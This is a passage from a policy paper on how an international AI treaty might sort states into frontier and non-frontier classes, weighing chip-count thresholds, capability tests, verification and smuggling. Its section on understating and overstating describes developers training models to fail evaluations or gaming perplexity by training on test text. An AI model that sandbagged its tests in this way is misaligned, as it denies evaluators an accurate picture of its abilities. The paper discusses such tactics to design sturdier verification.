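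State C's classification depends heavily on whose chips the treaty counts. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States and concluded that building locally does not guarantee a country control if foreign companies run the sites.

### A fixed line or a share of the world's stock

Drafters could set the line as a share of the world's chips instead of a fixed number. A line of 1 million H100e equals a line of 5 per cent when the world has 20 million, but the two soon differ as that total grows.

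For a fixed line, a state's crossing time depends only on its own growth:

years to cross = log(line ÷ starting stock) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A state that starts with 100,000 H100e and doubles its stock every year crosses 1 million after log(10) ÷ log(2), or about 3.3 years. For a share, the world's growth matters as well:

share after t years = starting share × (state's growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)^t

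The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, found that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock's growth will slow towards 2.5-fold a year, the rate used in the next table.

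| Years after signing | State's stock (H100e) | World stock (H100e) | State's share | 5% of world stock (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 20 million | 0.50% | 1 million |
| 1 | 200,000 | 50 million | 0.40% | 2.5 million |
| 2 | 400,000 | 125 million | 0.32% | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 800,000 | 313 million | 0.26% | 15.6 million |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 781 million | 0.20% | 39 million |

The state passes the fixed line during the fourth year. It never reaches the 5 per cent line, because the world's stock grows faster than its own, so its share shrinks every year even as its stock doubles. State E, starting from one-seventeenth of the fixed line and growing at OpenAI's recent pace, would take nearly six years to reach the 5 per cent line, compared with two for the fixed line.

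A threshold set as a share of chips also limits the size of the class, which would suit drafters who want a small one. Because 82 per cent of the chips are in the United States and China, at most three other states could have 5 per cent each.

However, if the treaty defines frontier states by their share of the world's chips, one state could push another out of the class by buying chips faster. China, which owns just over 5 per cent and whose share is falling, could lose frontier status this way while its models kept improving. No Chinese government would sign on those terms, so the treaty would need a rule that founding members keep their place. Classifying any one state would also require a count of all the world's chips, so an error in estimating how many were smuggled into China would slightly change France's share.

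### The American attempt of 2025

The United States once sorted nearly every country into three tiers by how many AI chips it could have. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set these tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, likened the tiers to first class, coach and no ticket.

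- The first tier held the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. They could buy chips with few restrictions.
- The second tier held most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Each country had a quota of 790 million on the American performance scale until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double this by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export rules.
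- The third tier held China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, which BIS would normally refuse.

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count against the quota. Companies that met American security standards could apply for their own allowances. For a company based in a second-tier country, the allowance was about 320,000 H100s in any one country over two years.

BIS assigned countries to tiers based on alliances, so Poland's place in the second tier did not depend on how many chips it had. The tiers limited how many chips countries could buy, but a country could not move up a tier by buying more, which avoided one problem with a holdings test. The rule would not have kept every second-tier country below the lower threshold used above, however. A second-tier country that signed an agreement could reach about 100,000 H100s, and the separate company allowances could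 take it well past that. A treaty could pair its threshold with a stricter cap on non-frontier states, but the cap would work only while the states imposing it controlled the chip supply.

The European Commission complained that the rule split the single market by putting 10 EU members in the first tier and 17 in the second. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the second tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. Lennart Heim, who studies computing and AI policy, pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that chips differ from missiles because a company can build a data centre anywhere and use it from home. A quota based on where chips are located therefore does not determine who benefits from them.

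BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It cited the burden on companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to second-tier status. India had made much the same complaint about the NPT in the 1960s. The United States came to agree with the complaint within four months of issuing the rule, though under a new president.

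Nothing as systematic has replaced the tiers. The US government has relied on individual licences and deals, and in the month it dropped the tiers it welcomed plans for a vast American and Emirati campus in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the finished campus would hold 20 million H100e, 400 times the basic quota and as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. In December 2025 the government also allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 of them have arrived. The November 2026 rule tightened controls on customers and on five transit countries but set no national quotas.

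### What inspectors could count

Sales records are the natural place to start because so few companies make the chips. Belfield finds that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. If those few companies reported every sale, a treaty body would know how many chips exist and who first bought them.

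It would also need to find where the chips went. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI based its estimate for Horinger partly on the cooling equipment, which limits how much power the chips can draw. This method gives a fair idea of the biggest sites, but by Epoch AI's estimate, more than half of the world's AI compute is at sites the dataset doesn't cover.

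Location checks could help establish where chips are. A computer at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives the chip's maximum distance from that computer. American officials increasingly favour such checks, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The checks work only if the chip responds, and they cannot show who is using it or for what.

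Inspectors can also check chip holdings in person. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Grunewald reports that Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values the chips missing at the time at about 111,000 H100e, so one company's unexplained stock could have put a country over the lower threshold.

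It is easier to verify that a state has enough chips for frontier status than to verify that it has stayed below the threshold. A state that wants frontier status will gladly show inspectors its chips, but one that has promised to remain non-frontier has an incentive to hide some, and proving that it has no more than it declares means searching for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban more than 16 H100e in any unmonitored place. To hide 100,000 H100e within that limit, a state would need 6,250 separate sites. Intelligence agencies would look for larger concentrations through supply records, power use and informants, supported by inspections at short notice.

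### What would escape the count

Smuggling is the best-documented gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates: 530,000, based on chips that left legal supply chains, and 700,000, based on sellers inside China. The range is wide mostly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI allowed for detection rates between 10 and 80 per cent. If the true figure was 1.6 million, smuggled chips made up most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025.

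A newer claim points towards the upper half of that range, though it covers a later date. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.3 million H100e at the ratio of computing to electrical power in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

Chip smuggling leaves traces. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) used Chinese government records to find universities buying restricted chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers detected signs of a restricted chip in Chinese models. Evidence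 like this can show that a state's declaration is false, but it seldom shows how much compute the state actually holds.

It can be hard to tell who owns chips even when the chips are not hidden, and an inspector who starts from a list of AI companies may miss some owners. According to financing documents that Grunewald describes, the Chinese developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

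Domestic production would be even harder to check, because a state that makes its own chips does not have to report any sales. This gap is small today because Huawei's output is low. It would grow if China solved its memory problem or if other countries built chip factories, and a treaty body would then need inspectors in factories as well as data centres.

### Do chips measure the right thing?

Holding chips shows only a state's potential, which is a poor reason to give it a privilege. Half the countries on McNamara's 1963 list of potential nuclear states never built a bomb. Chips are an even weaker sign of intent, since most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. Saudi Arabia could pass 1 million H100e with chips it rents to foreign companies, while State D, which has a strong developer but rents its chips, would stay in the lower class.

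The defence of sorting states by compute holdings is that states can turn potential into achievement much faster in AI than they could with nuclear weapons. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100 equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. A government with that many chips could hire researchers, or start from published weights, and have a serious model within months. This is a good reason to watch such a state closely, but a much weaker reason to place it in the frontier class, which lets states develop frontier AI without restriction. A holdings test would work better as a trigger for inspection, whichever class the state is in.

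The same chips can train models and run them, so State E could cross the line without training anything. Drafters could count only the chips used for training, but a developer can switch chips between the two uses in a day. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check how the chips are being used, and expect the inspectors to need constant physical access at first. The distinction matters less if the worry is that a state could run a million hostile agents, because the chips that run models are then the ones to count.

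The most damaging problem for a fixed line is that the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling. If drafters set the line at 100,000 H100s to catch every state able to train a certain model, and needs fell 10-fold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the line would have to drop to 16 H100s in under four years. Many university departments could afford that number, and the frontier class would by then include most of the world. If drafters instead want to identify which states are ahead, the line has to rise as the world's stock of compute grows, which in effect makes it a share of that stock.

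The usual answer is to revise the threshold regularly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for limits on training runs. One would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while other researchers favoured a review as often as every couple of months. Revision would be more disruptive for a line that sorts states than for a limit on training runs, where a change affects the next project. A new line could move a country from one class to the other while it was halfway through building a data centre, and every government near the line would lobby over where it went next.

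## Sorting states by demonstrated capability

Under a demonstrated capability test, a party is a frontier state if its developers have built AI with certain capabilities. The test measures what a state has built, unlike a chip count, which measures what it might build. An illustrative clause, not taken from any published draft, might read: "A frontier State is a Party one of whose developers has trained a model that the Agency has found able to complete the tasks in Annex 1." Drafters have to settle which capabilities count, what proves that a model has them, and who judges the proof.

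The NPT sorts states by demonstrated capability, defining nuclear-weapon states as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. An explosion worked well as proof because nobody had to judge whether a state qualified, although the test missed unexploded bombs such as South Africa's. AI has no equivalent, because outsiders can learn what a model can do only by running it.

Testing models directly is attractive because training compute is only a rough guide to ability. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number. Grok 3, an American model from February 2025, scores 139 on the index. Kimi K2 Thinking, which China's Moonshot released that November, scores 145, although Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took about 80 times as much compute to train. A training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would include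 Grok 3 but not Kimi K2 Thinking.

### A fixed bar or a relative one

A fixed bar is a stated task that a model must be able to do. One existing candidate is "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses to test models. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July 2026, UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, ran it on Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten.

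China would have qualified that month if the threshold were one success in ten attempts, but only the United States would have qualified if it were five. Luck also matters with so few attempts. A model with a true success rate of one in ten fails all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10), and a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time falls short of five successes in about one trial out of six. A treaty body could run a hundred attempts, which would not be expensive at the roughly $85 a run that UK AISI paid for a leading model. It would also have to set how much text the model may produce in each attempt, since models tend to get further when they can produce more.

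Choosing the task is harder. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks a related question about what conditions should lift a treaty's limits on training, and argues that a condition that accurately captures the risk is usually harder to verify. Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's proposal for a relatively accurate test, a randomised controlled trial of whether AI helps people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Such a trial might persuade most governments, but it would be slow, and a government that disliked the result could dispute the design. A multiple-choice biology exam takes only an afternoon to mark, but a model can pass it without being much help in a laboratory.

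A relative bar compares a state with the leader. An illustrative clause, again not from any published draft, might read: "A frontier State is a Party whose best model performs at least as well as the best model that any Party had twelve months earlier." This bar rises with the technology, but a state's class depends on what its rivals do, as it does with a share of the world's chips. The treaty body also has to know what the leader's best model is.

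### How far behind is China?

China's place in the class would matter most, and several organizations have measured how far it trails the United States. Epoch AI defines the lag on a given day as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In December 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

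A lag defined this way grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops suddenly. Since 2023 it has been both above and below six months, so a treaty with a six-month cutoff would have reclassified China because of release schedules.

CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the ability of the one and the difficulty of the other from the pattern of successes:

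probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points means ten times better odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. The 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times better odds, so it would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged the Chinese model to be level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

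Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that another Chinese model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested both Chinese models and found similar gaps. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and longer simulated attacks. The Chinese models trailed further on the simulated attacks.

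| Measured by | What it covers | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

The figures agree fairly well, considering that the testers used different tasks, but they do not show a steady trend. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months because of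 export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Even when states agree on a gap in scores, they can convert it to different numbers of months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by 8 index points, and puts the average lag at four months. It also estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. These figures differ because the frontier moves in jumps. A treaty with a six-month threshold would therefore have to specify the formula for calculating the lag as well as the number of months.

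Percentage gaps are even less useful. The Next Web (2026) put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October and called this the lowest on record. Both figures are compatible with a six-month lag, since two models can score similarly on one scale and differ a good deal in the hardest tasks they can do.

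### Sorting countries and the five states

Epoch AI describes the United States and China as far ahead of all other countries. Its index has few recent scores for the others. France's Mistral Medium 3 scored 135 in May 2025, with a wide margin of error (125 to 136). American models had passed that level the previous September, so by Epoch AI's method France was about eight months behind. Falcon-40B, a 2023 model from the United Arab Emirates, scored 102, well below the 117 of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this is weak evidence of what the Emirates can do now.

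Britain's position depends on how the treaty assigns models to countries. Epoch AI's list credits Google DeepMind's models to both the United States and the United Kingdom. The laboratory's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, against 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a month later. If the treaty counted Google DeepMind as British, Britain would have been ahead of the United States on that comparison. The table below assigns each model to the country of its developer's ultimate parent company.

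| | Simulated attack, 1 success in 10 | Simulated attack, 5 in 10 | Within 12 months of the leader | Within 6 months of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In | In | In | In |
| China | In, through Kimi K3 | Out in July 2026 | In, on all the 2026 figures | Depends on the test and the month |
| France | Probably out | Probably out | In, on its May 2025 score | Out |
| State A | In | In | In | In |
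| State B | In | Out at first, in later | In | In and out |
| State C | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| State D | In, if distilled models count | Uncertain | In, if distilled models count | Uncertain |
| State E | Out at signing, in later | Out at signing, in later | Out unless it catches up | Out unless it catches up |

State C drops out everywhere, and State D can qualify despite having few chips. Both results improve on a count of chips by location.

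The relative bar is hard to set so that exactly two states qualify. A twelve-month window is wide enough to include China reliably, but it would have admitted France in 2025. A six-month window would have excluded France, but also China for much of the time. Drafters could deal with this by letting a state stay in the class for several years once it has qualified, so that it would not lose its status because of a late release.

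### Perplexity as a yardstick

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki revived the idea of a single number for AI capability by proposing perplexity as a shared metric. A week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a proposal that concerns companies rather than states, calling on laboratories to agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI may get, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

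Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. The measure requires no human graders and still shows improvements after models have answered every question on an ordinary test correctly.

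Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and thought that limiting it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards success.

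All three objections apply to states, and the second becomes more serious. A laboratory under a limit has a reason to look weaker than it is. Under a two-class treaty, a state that has promised to stay below the line has the same reason, but a state that wants frontier status has a reason to look stronger. Either deception would be fairly easy. A developer can lower a model's perplexity on a test by training it on the test passages, and can raise it by making the model's predictions less confident, which need not make the model less useful. A non-frontier state could also do what Kaplan describes and use reinforcement learning to make its models better at cyberattacks while keeping their perplexity steady.

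Comparing models across countries is harder than comparing those of American laboratories. The parties would have to agree on the test text, and a model trained mainly on Chinese will do worse on English prose than its general ability would suggest. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the tester has to convert the results to a common unit such as bits per character. Anyone can measure a model whose weights are public, but measuring a closed model usually requires the developer's help. Outsiders could therefore check most leading Chinese models but few American ones.

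OpenAI's limits came with the condition that a laboratory show adequate safeguards before each step up, and this condition carries over to a treaty better than the yardstick does. To grant frontier status, a treaty could likewise require a state with a qualifying model to show that it can protect the weights from theft. That evidence would bear directly on the non-transfer obligation, and a capability test score can't replace it.

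### Models that nobody outside has tested

CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier covers only publicly released models, but Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported in November that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell.

A relative bar is very sensitive to delays in releasing models. If State A's developers held every model back for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and State B's released theirs at once, a measured lag of seven months would mean a real lag of fourteen, and B would fail a twelve-month bar that it appeared to pass. A could also decide whether B qualified, by hiding its best model if it wanted B in the class and bound not to transfer, or revealing the model if it wanted B out.

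The treaty could require every frontier state to submit its developers' best models for testing, whether or not they have been released. Governments have already done some testing with developers' cooperation. CAISI tested the capabilities of American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. But the United States and China are unlikely to give each other's officials access to an unreleased model, and a government would have to trust that the model it tested was the developer's best.

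### Understating and overstating

A non-frontier state that had broken its promise would want its model to fail capability tests. A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the developer trained the model to fail or that the testers prompted it badly. UK AISI says its tests probably slightly understate what models with published weights can do, because it did not tune the tests to them. CAISI ran its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2 with instructions from its developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without those instructions. If wording alone can lower scores that much when everyone is trying to get the best result, a developer that wanted a poor result could probably arrange one.

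Scholefield and colleagues report Righetti's advice that a model which fails such a test for a dangerous ability is likely to be safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This is sensible when the developer is honest. Under a treaty, a failed test would be good evidence of safety only if inspectors had the weights and enough time to train the model further on the task, which would show whether it had the ability all along.

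States that want frontier status would have the opposite motive, and developers' own results can already overstate how good their models are. DeepSeek's published figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI, which had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, found a gap of eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on a software test that CAISI had never published, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The developers need not have lied, because a company can report only the benchmarks on which its model does well, and published questions tend to end up in training data.

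Secret tests give the most reliable results, but a government will be slow to accept a result based on tasks it has never seen, especially if a rival wrote them. The parties could each contribute sealed tasks to a common pool and publish a digital fingerprint of each one before testing. After each round, the treaty body could open the tasks it had used, so that everyone could check against the fingerprints that nobody had changed them.

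Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent at publication, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. Understanding AI points out that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93 per cent is impossible without cheating. Scores on three school mathematics contests in CAISI's tests are now also near the maximum. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 96 and 97 per cent on them and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100, although the two models were far apart overall. On PortBench, the unpublished software test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

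As scores on a test approach the maximum, the gap between the leader and the followers shrinks, so under a relative bar every state with a competent developer would seem to have caught up. The treaty body would need to regularly replace its tests with harder ones. Each replacement would give states a chance to argue about the ranking, because no two tests rank models in quite the same order. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models at designing web pages and other front-end code. A week later, Kimi K3 failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts Kimi K3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself listed, and ahead of Anthropic's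 Claude Fable 5 on 12. Chinese and American negotiators could each propose a test that sounded fair but gave the result they wanted.

### Capability from someone else's model

A model can pass a test because its developer copied the ability from a stronger one, a practice called distillation. The United States accuses Chinese companies of doing this. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described accusations of intellectual property theft and new American threats in July 2026. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

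Chinese officials had already answered the charge in talks that July by defending distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The article also quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Distillation is indeed common, and it is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. This evidence does not show how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation.

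The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's uneven results, in which it is much weaker at cyberattacks. This is plausible, since a developer can copy only what appears in the stronger model's outputs, and American companies put safeguards on their models' cyber abilities. But Moonshot may instead have focused on coding, which its customers pay for.

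Whether distilled ability counts matters a great deal for State D. If the treaty's purpose is to bind every state that has something worth transferring, D's model should count. A distilled model that can attack a power grid is as dangerous as any other model with that ability, and D keeps the weights whatever State A does later. The argument against counting it is that D could not have built the model alone and may fall behind again if State A's companies cut off access.

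If A's companies sell access to their best models and D's developer uses the answers for distillation, A has also arguably helped D acquire the technology. A treaty that forbids such help would need to specify what A must do to prevent it, such as checking who the companies' largest customers are and watching for unusual patterns of questions.

A state could qualify even more quickly by using published weights. Moonshot announced that it would release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July 2026, eleven days after it unveiled the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any state with enough chips can run it, so a fixed bar that required only having a capable model would soon admit nearly every state. The illustrative clause at the start of this section avoids this problem by requiring that a party's own developer trained the model. Like the cutoff clause, it would still have to rule out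 a downloaded model that State E had only trained a little further.

UK AISI stresses that nobody can withdraw weights once they are public, and that users can remove the safeguards. Under a non-transfer treaty, publishing a controlled model's weights would count as transferring it to every country. According to Epoch AI, nearly all leading Chinese models have published weights, while the leading American ones do not. If China became a frontier state, it would have to stop its companies from publishing the weights of their best models. Beijing might reasonably doubt that the status was worth this, and it could easily decline by withholding a model from the capability test or letting it do badly.

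### Who would judge

The bodies now best able to judge capability belong to governments with a stake in the result. When CAISI first published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". Political control can also delay publication. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated.

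The measurements themselves show less sign of bias. CAISI and UK AISI both found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, and CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with published weights at the time of its release. But Britain is an American ally, and China took no part in either study. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model, so a shared evaluator need not be slow. According to Just Security, the United States and nine other governments already share evaluation methods.

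Small technical choices in testing could decide a close case even with an honest judge. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models write attacks on a web browser's code. It scored 24 per cent in the joint assessment two weeks later. The difference is about three times the first figure's standard error, so it probably came from the test set-up rather than chance.

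An independent council of experts could sort the states. Finke considers such a council for deciding when to relax limits on AI development and expects states to be wary of it. The council may weigh dangers differently from a government, or be more cautious than all the governments together, and states would see this as a loss of sovereignty. The worry seems stronger when the council's decision fixes a country's rank. According to Scholefield and colleagues, UK AISI itself has said that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe, and a council sorting states would have to rely on the same immature science.

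The EU's AI Act offers a legal template that relies less on any single test. Article 51 places a general-purpose model in a higher class, with extra duties, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative but vague, and the Act doesn't define it in months, so it adds a presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualify. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, which the Commission can reject. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed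 the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

A treaty clause on this pattern, written here for illustration and not taken from a published draft, might read: "A Party whose developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is presumed to be a frontier State. The Party may rebut the presumption, and the Council may designate any other Party whose models show equivalent capabilities." Designation would cover states with efficient developers, such as DeepSeek, that stay below the compute threshold. Companies in the EU rebut the presumption to avoid a classification that brings only duties, but frontier status would also bring a privilege, so a state with one large, mediocre model would readily accept it. It would be safer for crossing the threshold to trigger an examination, after which the Council would decide the state's status.

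The IAEA has ranked countries by technology since the 1950s. Under Article VI of its Statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten members (raised from five by amendments) "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" for the next Board. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects the rest of the 35-member Board. The Statute does not define "most advanced" or prescribe a test for it. The arrangement has lasted because a Board seat is valuable but does not determine which countries may have reactors.

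Even so, the Board has put politics ahead of technology. South Africa long held the seat for the most advanced member in Africa. In 1977 the Board gave that seat to Egypt, which had a small research reactor, although South Africa had a uranium industry and its own enrichment plant. Most members objected to apartheid and had good reasons to want South Africa off the Board, but a comparison of the two countries' nuclear technology could not have justified the change. An AI council with the same discretion could leave out a capable state that its members disliked, and that state would then have no duty as a frontier state to keep its models from spreading. Requiring both A and B to agree to each designation would protect them from being outvoted, but it would also let either of them keep a rival's ally out of the class.

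## What happens to states that cross the line after signing

Suppose State E signs as a non-frontier state and two years later has more chips than the treaty's threshold. Inspectors can establish that E now meets the factual test for frontier status, but whether its legal class changes depends on a rule that the drafters have to write. Under the NPT, for example, India's class stayed the same after it exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

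Drafters have at least four rules to choose from.

- **Closed class.** The crossing state remains a non-frontier state. If it crossed by developing frontier AI, it has broken the treaty. The NPT works this way.
- **Automatic change.** The state becomes a frontier state on the day it meets the test, with all the rights and duties of the class.
- **Admission by vote.** Meeting the test only allows a state to apply, and a council or the other parties decide.
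- **Duty without privileges.** The state gains no veto and no right to help from frontier states, but it must keep its technology from spreading as a frontier state would.

The last rule leaves open whether the state may keep what it has built. A strict version would still treat the crossing as a breach, while a lenient one would tolerate it, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group tolerated India's weapons in 2008 in return for promises about exports.

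### When crossing pays

A government deciding whether to cross will compare what it gains with what it risks. It has reason to cross if:

V + S > C + pL

Here V is the value of the capability, S is the value of any new status, C is the cost of acquiring the capability, p is the chance of a penalty and L is its size. Each rule changes some of these terms. The table adds q, the chance that a vote favours the state, and T, what the state loses, such as export sales, by accepting the transfer duty. The right-hand column uses invented values in arbitrary units: V = 10, S = 4, C = 6, p = 0.3, L = 20 and T = 1.

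| Rule | The state crosses if | With the invented values |
|---|---|---|
| Closed class | V > C + pL | No (10 against 12) |
| Automatic change | V + S > C | Yes (14 against 6) |
| Vote, where admission cancels the penalty | V + qS > C + (1 − q)pL | Yes, if q is above 0.2 |
| Duty without privileges, strict | V − T > C + pL | No (9 against 12) |
| Duty without privileges, lenient | V − T > C | Yes (9 against 6) |

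Automatic change gives states the strongest incentive to cross the line because it adds a reward and removes the penalty. A vote can create nearly as strong an incentive. In this example, a one-in-five chance of admission makes crossing worthwhile, because a state that wins the vote escapes punishment for having built the model. If the penalty applied even to states that later won admission, the break-even chance would rise to one in two. A treaty that uses votes should therefore make states apply before they build.

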